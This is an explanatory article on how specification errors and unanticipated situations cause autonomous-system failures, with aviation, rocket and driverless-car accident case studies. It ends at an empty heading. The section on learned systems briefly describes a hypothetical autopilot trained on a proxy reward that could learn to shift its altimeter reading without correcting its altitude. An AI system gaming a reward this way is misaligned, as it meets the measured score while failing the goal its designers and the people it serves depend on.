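# Human error in specifying autonomous systems, and the problem of recognising situations nobody anticipated

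## How behaviour is specified, and where errors enter

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions for some time without a person deciding on each one. Aircraft autopilots have done this within narrow bounds for about a century, and spacecraft, driverless cars and software agents built on machine learning now do it across a wider range of tasks. People specify the machine's behaviour in advance, with particular situations in mind, by writing rules or formulas or by defining a score for a learning process to maximise. Mistakes in the specification limit the machine's reliability, and so do unanticipated situations, which are combinations of conditions that the designers did not consider. Designers cannot easily list these situations in advance, and a machine in one may have no signal that anything is unusual.

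Requirements engineering, the branch of engineering closest to the problem, works out what a system should achieve before anybody builds it. Its standard examples are lifts and turnstiles, but its vocabulary also applies to aircraft. The autopilot is a good first case because its task is narrow and many of its rules are public.

### What an autopilot does

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces in place of the pilot. The two-axis type in most small aircraft controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking left or right), according to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It can hold a heading and an altitude, or follow a course from the navigation system. At any moment it is in a mode, which is a small set of control rules, and most modes have a target. In "altitude hold" mode, for example, the target might be 10,000 feet.

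In the system that the avionics maker Garmin describes in *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026), the altitude that the autopilot holds depends on how the mode began. If the pilot presses the ALT key, the autopilot holds the current altitude, to the nearest 10 feet, regardless of the "selected altitude" displayed above the altimeter. When the autopilot is instead capturing a selected altitude, it switches to altitude hold within 50 feet of that altitude and holds it, without the pilot pressing anything at the changeover. In the aircraft that *TM 1-1510-225-10* covers, the system makes two such automatic changes in a row, from the pilot's chosen climb mode to a capture mode and then to hold. The system in Garmin's *Basic Autopilot Operation* also has a default. If the pilot engages the autopilot without first switching on the flight director, which computes steering guidance, the autopilot holds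 whatever attitude the aircraft has at that moment.

Regulations also limit how the modes may behave. The US rule for large aircraft, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), restricts how abruptly engaging the system or switching modes may change the flight path. Later paragraphs of the rule, in the copy on the legal reference site LegalFix, require a means of preventing the system from guiding the aircraft to an unsafe speed. They also require a display of the current mode, including transitions, and the position of a selector switch does not count as one.

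Finally, an autopilot can disconnect. Under the same rule, each pilot must have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel, and any disengagement must trigger a light and a sound. Autopilots sometimes disconnect without a command, and *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guide for flight crews, lists causes that include an accidental press of the button, a failure of the air data computer (which calculates altitude and speed from air pressure) and activation of the stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall. The fallback is what happens once automation cannot continue. It may be a person taking over, as is normal for an autopilot, or a move to a state that the designers believe to be safe.

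### Requirements, specifications and what lies between them

Somebody has to write down what an autopilot should do before it can do it, and Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the structure of such specifications in the 1990s. Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic issues such as control and the meaning of requirements. Jackson explains in *The meaning of requirements* (1997) that they started by distinguishing the machine that engineers will build from the environment in which they will install it. For an avionics system, the environment includes the pilot, the airframe and engines, the surrounding air and the runways.

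A requirement states what should be true in the system's environment when the system works. A specification states how the system must respond to its inputs. The two differ because customers usually care about things that the machine cannot directly sense or control. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrated this with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the controlling computer receives a signal only when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier part of the way, not when a visitor enters. It can only lock and unlock the barrier, so it cannot make anyone insert a coin.

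Jackson and Zave therefore count a requirement as a specification only if it passes three tests. It must mention only events that the machine shares with the environment, constrain only events that the machine controls, and state its conditions in terms of what has already happened. "Keep the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes" comes close to passing. It secures the zoo's requirement only because of certain facts about turnstiles: a locked barrier stops a push, and no one enters without pushing first. Such facts are environment assumptions, which are things the designers take to be true of the world, the sensors or the people involved. If they are false, the system can meet its specification and still fail the requirement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that draws its definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering",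 uses the terms "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" for the same idea.

Write E for the environment assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The relation that must hold is

E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows by logic from E and S together. Jackson stresses that it must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument for the turnstile needs the fact that a locked barrier stops a push, that fact belongs in E, where someone can check it. Axel van Lamsweerde, another requirements researcher, calls such a derivation a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, adds the condition that all the statements be consistent with one another. The condition matters, since any conclusion whatever follows from a contradiction, and a specification at odds with itself would otherwise "satisfy" every requirement put to it.

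The relation also separates verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification is the right one, including whether R is what people wanted, whether E is true, and whether R follows from E and S.

### The altitude example

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 100 feet of a chosen altitude. The autopilot receives an altimeter reading based on air pressure, not the true altitude, so the designers write the specification in terms of that reading. *TM 55-1510-220-10*, an aircraft manual, describes altitude hold as maintaining the *pressure altitude* at which the aircraft was flying when the pilot pressed the switch.

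Let c be the chosen altitude, h the true altitude and a the altimeter reading, all in feet.

- Requirement: |h − c| ≤ 100.
- Specification: |a − c| ≤ 70.
- Environment assumption: |a − h| ≤ 30.

The true altitude can differ from the chosen one by at most the error in the reading plus the distance of the reading from the target:

|h − c| ≤ |h − a| + |a − c| ≤ 30 + 70 = 100.

The requirement follows, and the satisfaction argument is complete.

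An altimeter takes its pressure from a static port, a small opening in the side of the aircraft. Suppose ice seals the port while the aircraft is level at its chosen altitude of 10,000 feet. The air in the line behind the ice stays at the same pressure, so the altimeter keeps reading 10,000. If rising air then lifts the aircraft to 10,600 feet, the autopilot makes no correction because the reading has not changed. The specification is still met exactly, with |a − c| = 0, and an engineer who checked the autopilot against it would find nothing wrong. But the aircraft is 600 feet from its chosen altitude, 500 feet more than the requirement allows. Meeting the specification guarantees the requirement only if the reading is within 30 feet of the true altitude, and here that assumption is false.

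The example is slightly simplified, since "keep the reading within 70 feet" does not quite meet Jackson and Zave's tests for a specification. The autopilot affects the reading only indirectly, through the motors that move the control surfaces. A strict specification would define which motor commands follow which readings, and would also assume that the aircraft responds to those commands as expected. That assumption can fail too, for instance in a violent downdraught.

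Jackson gives a close parallel from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, which contributed to the accident. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. The current was a proxy for the valve's position, just as the reading in the altitude example is a proxy for the altitude.

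This can happen without any part breaking. Van Lamsweerde's running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the engine speeds up to drive the air conditioner. The handbrake then releases without the driver pressing the accelerator, even though the sensor is accurate and the software is correct.

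### Kinds of specification error

A specification error is a wrong, missing or conflicting rule, or a false assumption about the environment, that makes a system do the wrong thing even when it is built exactly as specified. Each kind of error breaks the relation between the environment assumptions (E), the specification (S) and the requirements (R) in a different way.

If the designers had allowed the reading to stray 90 feet from the target, the sum would be 120 feet, and the aircraft could leave its band even if every assumption were true. That would be a wrong rule. A missing rule is harder to spot because there is no text to check. For example, an autopilot with rules only about altitude can stall an aircraft that is losing engine power. It raises the nose to stay level, which slows the aircraft, so it raises the nose further until the wing stalls. The aircraft meets every altitude rule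 until then. The regulation against guidance to an unsafe speed supplies the missing rule in this case.

Closing it can create a conflict, though. An aircraft that has lost most of its power may be able to hold its altitude or keep a safe speed, but not both. Two reasonable rules then require incompatible actions, and unless someone has specified which takes priority, the outcome depends on incidental details of the implementation. Rules written for people contain many such tensions. Under Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible but not cut in, and has to judge when to do so.

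Assumptions vary in how reliable they are. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that follow from natural law and always hold, hypotheses that tend to hold (for example, that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°), and expectations about what people will do, which a machine cannot enforce. Jackson adds that a new system can alter the environment it enters, especially traffic patterns and human habits, so the assumptions have to describe the world as it will be after installation, which someone must predict.

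Errors also enter one step earlier, when somebody turns ordinary language into a precise rule. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to check a drone's control system against Britain's Rules of the Air. The regulations run to some 15,000 words, and the researchers formalised a very small subset, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. Other researchers formalised German traffic law on overtaking, under which a driver changing lanes must not "endanger" anyone behind. The legislature had not specified what distance and speed that meant, so the researchers had to decide for themselves. A formal rule written this way can be exact and still differ from what the legislature intended.

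Specification errors are distinct from coding errors, component failures and operator mistakes. If a programmer reverses a sign so that the autopilot descends when it should climb, the specification is right but the code is wrong, and verification can in principle catch the error. Jackson attributes the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to this kind of programming error. If a motor seizes, a component has failed. If the pilot dials in 11,000 feet instead of 10,000, the operator has made a mistake. Sogokon and colleagues report a similar distinction in the car industry between functional safety, which concerns hazards from hardware and software malfunctions, and nominal safety, which concerns a vehicle's decisions when nothing has malfunctioned.

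These categories overlap more than the examples suggest. An investigator could fairly record an iced-over port as a component failure, because it is a physical fault. But it also makes an assumption in the autopilot's specification false, because the designers treated the sensing line as outside the machine. The pilot's wrong entry might likewise count as a broken expectation, if the designers relied on pilots never making one. Since one event can fit two categories, any count of causes depends partly on who classified them. This applies to claims such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

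### Not foreseen, not recognised, wrongly handled

When a system's rules do not suit a situation, the failure can lie in different places. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue that autonomous systems will face conditions nobody has conceived of, that current languages cannot describe many of the conditions people can conceive of, and that even when an engineer can describe a condition, it may be unclear what the system should do. As an example, they ask whether a robot that parks cars will discover a child left inside, and what it will do if it does.

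Those two questions can have different answers at run time as well as during design, as the static port shows. If no designer thought of ice in the port, there is no rule about it, and the failure is one of foresight. If the designers did think of it, they may have fitted a second port and a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm or takes over when a stated condition is broken. This monitor compares the readings from the two ports. If both ports ice over together, the readings agree and the monitor does not trip, so the system fails to recognise a situation its designers foresaw. If only one port ices over, the system recognises the problem but responds poorly. The monitor trips and the autopilot disconnects as specified, which leaves the pilot in cloud with two altimeters that disagree and no sign of which is right.

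A system "recognises" a situation, in this sense, when some signal inside it changes and sets off a response, which requires no understanding. In the aircraft described in *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a pilot cannot select altitude capture while the air data computer is invalid, because that failure was foreseen and a rule was written for it. A reading that is frozen but plausible might not trigger any such rule.

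A monitor on a general symptom can catch a situation that nobody anticipated. A stick shaker, for example, responds to an approaching stall whatever the cause, including causes that no designer listed. But such a monitor cannot provide a response fitted to the cause, so it usually triggers something broad, such as disconnecting, and the fallback must then handle the situation.

### Specifying systems that learn

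In a conventional autopilot, a person wrote each rule. A learned system is instead specified by a criterion, and a training process adjusts many parameters until the system's behaviour meets it.

One form of criterion is a reward function, the numerical score that a learning system is trained to maximise. If r(t) is the reward at step t, training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected value of r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A designer who wanted altitude hold might set r = −|a − c|, so that the reward is highest when the reading a matches the chosen altitude c. The true altitude h is not in the formula, so if the port is frozen and the reading is stuck at c, an aircraft 600 feet too high earns the maximum reward. Unlike a fixed rule, training can also search for behaviour that improves the reading without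 correcting the altitude. If flying slightly sideways happened to shift the pressure at the port and bring the reading nearer the target, training would favour flying sideways.

Training data can also specify behaviour. Engineers collect examples, such as labelled images or recordings of human driving, and the learning process fits a pattern to them. No one states the rule, and many rules can fit the same examples. Some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays reached high accuracy by using features unrelated to the disease. Training also relies on a large assumption about the environment, seldom written out, that the inputs in use will resemble the examples. An out-of-distribution input, which comes from a different source or pattern than the training data, violates this assumption. The model still produces an output, but no one has written a rule for what that output should be.

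Developers of language models, which generate text and increasingly operate software, add a third form of specification, written instructions in ordinary prose. These are easy to read and revise, but they are as vague as the Highway Code. A model's response to them is also a product of training, so an instruction does not bind the way a line of conventional code does.

Some of the difficulty does not come from learning. Harel and colleagues argue that many of the challenges they describe would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, or if engineers went back to conventional programming. The altitude example supports their view, since it involves no learning.

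### Stated conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

Developers can make specification more manageable by restricting where the system works. An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which developers intend a system to operate. A driverless taxi's domain might be certain mapped streets, below a certain speed, without snow. The domain records some of the environment assumptions in the relation above and gives the system definite conditions to check, so that it can stop or hand over control when they no longer hold. However, the domain covers only the conditions that someone thought to name. A taxi could be on a dry, mapped street at a permitted speed when a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road.

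Aviation has a comparable practice. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) treats an autopilot's performance separately in normal, "rare normal" and non-normal conditions, and lists conditions to consider under each. US rules require equipment on large aircraft to perform its intended function under "foreseeable operating conditions", so the scope of the requirement depends heavily on which conditions count as foreseeable.

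The FAA sets numerical limits on the probability of failures, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. A failure condition with major effects must have an average probability below one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit for a catastrophic condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, is one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA calls this "extremely improbable", meaning that the condition is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, so a given catastrophic condition at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average. The limit applies to each condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would have a combined rate of one in ten million per flight hour. The FAA also requires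 that no single failure be enough to cause a catastrophe. Its final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for safety assessments across an aircraft's systems, including flight controls and engines.

Engineers can estimate such a figure for parts that wear out by combining the failure rates of components, but they have no comparable method for design mistakes. Regulators recognised this once aircraft began to depend on software. For development errors, they ask for a more rigorous process instead of a figure, with levels from A (for functions whose failure could be catastrophic) down to E. Testing cannot supply the figure either, because it is impractical to fly the hours needed to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion.

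Unlike wear in a part, a specification error is present in every aircraft of the type from the first flight, and it causes a failure whenever the situation that triggers it arises. Suppose ice blocks a static port once in ten million flight hours, and the result is catastrophic because the system has no suitable rule. The aircraft then misses the target by a factor of 100, however reliable its components are. A safety assessment would show this only if someone had thought of the ice and included it in the calculation.

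## What accident investigations show

Accidents sometimes reveal conditions that nobody put into a safety assessment. Investigators can often use the recovered recorders, computers and design documents to work out which rule was in force at each second and what the designers had assumed. The six cases here run from 1993 to 2025. An airliner that ran off a runway in Warsaw, a rocket that broke up on its first flight and a test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona all had working parts. The other three, all involving airliners, began with false sensor data or, in the most recent case, probably with corrupted data inside a computer.

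### Lufthansa 2904 at Warsaw, 1993

After landing, an airliner slows down using wheel brakes, thrust reversers that turn engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers and spoilers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand after a reverser deployed during the climb. The Airbus A320 therefore keeps both locked until its computers have evidence of a landing.

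According to a technical account on the website of the University of Bielefeld, the logic accepted either of two kinds of evidence. Both main landing gears could be on the ground, or one could be on the ground while its wheels turned at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. If *left* and *right* are true when the gear on that side is on the ground, and w is the wheel speed in knots, the rule was roughly

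unlock if (*left* and *right*) or ((*left* or *right*) and w ≥ 72).

The wheel brakes had their own condition, that the wheels had spun up to 80% of a computed reference speed. The airline needed an aircraft that could brake whenever it was on the runway. The rule meets this need only if an aircraft on the runway always either rests on both gears or turns its wheels fast.

On 14 September 1993 the Warsaw tower warned the crew of Lufthansa 2904 about windshear, an abrupt change in the wind. Another Lufthansa flight had just reported it on landing. The pilot flying increased speed, as the flight manual instructed, according to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*. The wind then shifted to a tailwind. At a height of 50 feet, the aircraft had an airspeed of 158.8 knots, about 20 knots above the recommended figure, and a ground speed of 172 knots, according to the official report (copy at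 the University of Bielefeld).

The crew landed with one wing low, a normal technique in a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway in 3 millimetres of standing water, and its wheels skimmed over the water instead of spinning up. The pilot pressed the brake pedals, felt no braking and asked the pilot in the right-hand seat to help. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only when the left gear touched down and compressed, nine seconds after the right gear and 755 metres further on. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* reports that the wheel brakes started working even later. By then the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

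Each part of the logic behaved as its designers had specified. The crew knew they were on the ground but could not override the computers. There is little record of what changed afterwards, but according to a personal blog, c0t0d0s0's *The stormy landing approach in Hamburg last year* (2009), Airbus modified the braking software. A rule that accepts weaker evidence of a landing also makes it easier for the spoilers or reversers to deploy in flight.

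### Ariane 501, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 inherited its inertial reference units from Ariane 4. These units measure the rocket's movement and attitude for the guidance computer. Ariane 5 carried two, identical in hardware and software, so that one could replace the other. On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket behaved normally for 36 seconds, then both units failed together (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded (inquiry board chairman Lions, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

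The fault lay in a routine that aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for a short time after lift-off so that they could restart a countdown quickly if they halted it in the last seconds. On Ariane 5 it served no purpose in flight but still ran for about the first 40 seconds. One value it calculated grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large for the 16-bit integer.

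Programmers can protect a conversion of this kind by first checking the size of the number. Ariane's programmers had done so for several comparable variables in the same part of the code. They left this one unchecked to save computing time, reasoning that the value could not physically grow so large. This assumption about the rocket's environment held for years on Ariane 4 but became false when engineers reused the code in a different rocket.

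A second rule allowed an error in a useless calculation to cause the loss of the vehicle. The specification required a unit that encountered such an error to shut down its processor and leave the work to the other unit. This is sensible if errors come from random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. But both units were running the same program and measuring the same motion, and the backup had shut down one data cycle earlier. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the guidance computer treated as flight measurements, and the engine nozzles swung to full deflection.

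Ground tests could have exposed the problem. But according to BTW Media, the project had left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units, and the closed-loop tests simulated the units' outputs instead of using the real units. Checking the units against that specification therefore could not reveal the problem. The inquiry board recommended switching the alignment routine off at lift-off, including as much real equipment as feasible in future tests, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data.

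### The Uber test car at Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

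 Herzberg was crossing well away from any crosswalk.

The software detected objects, sorted each into a class such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and used the class to predict where the object would go. It could assign the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians at a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog SF, 2019).

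Radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software first classified her as a vehicle, Fortune (2019) reported. It then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never tracked her as steadily crossing the road. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

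The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres per second. If hard braking slowed it by 7 metres per second every second, it needed about 26 metres to stop. It was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her, which was enough room to stop, but only about 23 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. Full braking at that point would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 15 miles an hour. But another rule delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, because the human operator was expected to step in.

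The operator was streaming a television show, according to the Tempe police, and braked only after the impact. Uber also disabled the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, METRO Magazine reported. After the accident, the company changed the software extensively. The new version kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and removed the one-second delay.

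### Qantas 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth. Its three air data inertial reference units supplied the flight control computers with speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines when the wing stalls). One unit began sending brief false values for all its parameters. Two minutes later the computers pitched the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

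The designers had foreseen spikes and written a filter for them. In outline, the computers compared the three angle-of-attack values, and if one jumped away from the others, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A short spike was over by then, but if a second spike arrived just as the hold ended, the computers accepted it as a genuine reading. The flyingpenguin blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes the ATSB as saying that the algorithm was "generally very effective" but could not manage spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The false value indicated that the wing was close to stalling, so the stall protection lowered the nose. The ATSB found that the other two units worked correctly throughout.

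The filter relied on the assumption that a faulty unit would not produce spikes with that spacing. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* cites the bureau's finding that this was the only known case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

Investigators never found out why the unit failed. They judged radio transmissions from a nearby naval station unlikely to be responsible. Radiation can also change data in a chip, but later accounts differ on how likely investigators thought this was. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, reports that they considered it extremely unlikely, while Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) says they considered it possible. The redesign did not depend on knowing the cause, because the new filter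 had to handle the spikes whatever produced them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane behave like its predecessors. When the angle of attack rose too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them if the reading was still high.

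Each activation used one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within a few seconds, as they would to any other unwanted movement of the stabiliser. Its hazard assessment therefore rated the failure "major" in normal flight, rather than catastrophic. That rating did not require the deeper analysis that a worse one would have.

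On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a recently installed angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the control column from the moment of take-off, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed back less, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the faulty sensor was the only one supplying MCAS with angle-of-attack data, and that Boeing had not told pilots about the system.

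Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to respond. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a false reading soon after take-off, and its crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required. At the speed they had reached, air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would treat the malfunction was wrong in both crashes (Albright, 2019).

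Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Each change in the redesigned MCAS replaces an assumption with a rule. The system now compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot command more than the pilot can overcome by pulling on the control column.

### JetBlue 1230, 2025

The most recent case is still under investigation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command. The NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025), gives an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board. The autopilot stayed engaged. An aircraft can therefore meet the requirement in the earlier altitude example, staying within 100 feet of its chosen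 altitude, and still throw people out of their seats.

The suspected cause was one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which records that mechanics replaced ELAC 2, tested the system and found no further faults. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, an early notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, describes a pitch-down of four to five seconds that probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

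Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus alerted operators that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have this weakness. European and US regulators ordered airlines to remove L104 before the next flight. The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, a large part of the world fleet, and most needed only a return to the previous version. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, L104 was itself a safety update, meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

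The Sun's involvement is disputed. A high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. But Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found Airbus's reference to intense solar radiation "somewhat puzzling", because radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. The large solar event of that autumn came on 11 November. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible trigger, and reports that Airbus reached the radiation explanation by ruling out other scenarios on a test rig with real aircraft components.

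The distinction between solar storms and cosmic rays matters for judging the design. Designers might conceivably have left out solar storms because they are unusual, but cosmic rays reach every aircraft on every flight, and regulators have published guidance on their effects for years. Airliners defend against cosmic rays mainly through redundancy, in which several computers perform the same calculation and the system rejects a result that disagrees. Software can add further protection. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) recalls working on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, where the team kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

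Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other channels did not cross-check, but calls any account of the cause a guess. If so, the false assumption was that existing safeguards would also cover the new function. The NTSB's preliminary report lists a concern with the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor". Neither that report nor EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July, mentions radiation. The directive keeps the ban on L104 and lets airlines install approved later versions.

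### Specification errors and component faults

The table sets the cases side by side, beginning with those in which no part failed.

| Case | Faulty part at the start | Assumption that failed | Who had relevant knowledge beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | None | An aircraft on the runway has both gears down or its wheels spinning | Pilots who landed on one gear in crosswinds |
| Ariane 501 | None | Horizontal speed stays within Ariane 4's range | Engineers who planned Ariane 5's trajectory |
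| Tempe | None | Pedestrians cross at crosswalks | Any road user |
| Qantas 72 | One sensor unit | False spikes do not arrive 1.2 seconds apart | Probably nobody |
| 737 MAX | One sensor (Lion Air) | The reading is true, or pilots quickly counter its effects | Boeing, which had assessed false activation |
| JetBlue 1230 | Possibly one computer, through corrupted data | Unknown; perhaps that existing safeguards covered new software | Specialists in radiation effects, in general terms |

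The Warsaw, Ariane 501 and Tempe accidents were clear cases of specification error. Replacing every part with an identical new one would not have prevented them.

The Qantas and Lion Air accidents involved component faults that the specifications handled badly. Parts fail on every type of aircraft, and designers have to specify what happens when they do. On the A330, readings from two healthy units contradicted those from the faulty one, and on the 737 MAX a second sensor was available for comparison, but in both cases the specification let one false source move the aircraft's nose. Ethiopian 302 is good evidence for this reading, because it involved a different aircraft and a different sensor but the same rule.

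The JetBlue incident shows how the diagnosis of a failure can change with the evidence. Mechanics in Tampa treated it as a faulty computer and replaced the unit. A month later, Airbus was treating it as a weakness in every computer with the same software. Responsibility for that software is also unclear to outsiders. According to a message in the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the function in question ran on software outside its responsibility.

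Official statements of cause do not settle whether an accident resulted from operator error or specification error. The Polish investigators at Warsaw put the crew's decisions first and listed the design of the braking logic among the contributing factors. At Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. According to METRO Magazine's account of the board meeting, it listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. A reader who counted only the headline causes would record two operator errors and no specification errors. Those causes are incomplete but accurate, since a go-around at Warsaw or an attentive operator at Tempe would probably have prevented the accident.

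### Who could have foreseen the situation

In most of these cases, somebody already knew the fact that the rule failed to account for. Trajectory engineers knew how fast Ariane 5 would accelerate. Airline pilots knew that one landing gear touches down first in a crosswind landing, and that wheels can skim on a flooded runway. Most people know that pedestrians cross roads wherever it suits them. The people who wrote the rules left these facts out, and better communication within their organisations might have been enough to prevent that.

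Warsaw is the hardest of the three to judge. Each condition was ordinary, but the accident required extra speed, a shift in the wind, a long landing in which one side touched down first, and standing water all at once. Some of these conditions were linked, since the same weather front brought both the wind and the rain, and the crew added speed because of the windshear warning. A designer who multiplied their separate probabilities, as if they were independent, would have seriously underestimated the chance of them occurring together.

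Boeing made a different kind of mistake. It had considered a false activation of MCAS, but misjudged how this would affect a crew who were also facing a stall warning and conflicting instruments. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, even though the risk was by then known.

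Qantas 72 comes closest to a situation that no reasonable designer would have foreseen. The designers had anticipated spikes, and their filter handled nearly all of them. Finding the gap would have meant asking what happens if a second spike occurs exactly when the hold expires. A systematic search of spike timings might have found it, if someone had thought timing worth searching.

The designers had a chance to avoid harm in both accidents even without predicting a woman with a bicycle or an oversized number. At Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the object, for example from vehicle to bicycle. Those changes showed that the system had not reliably identified the object, and a rule could have slowed the car for that reason alone. On Ariane 501, the software detected an error, but the response was designed on the assumption that a processor had broken.

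Three of the systems had also changed shortly before they failed. Ariane 5 reused old code in a new rocket, Boeing put new engines on an old airframe and wrote software to hide the difference, and Airbus updated a flight control computer that had worked for years. A contributor to the mailing-list thread on the A320 found it astonishing that the developers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Changed systems deserve particular suspicion, but nearly all working aircraft and rockets also contain modified older designs, so a high share of changed systems among the failures may mean little.

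### Hindsight and selection

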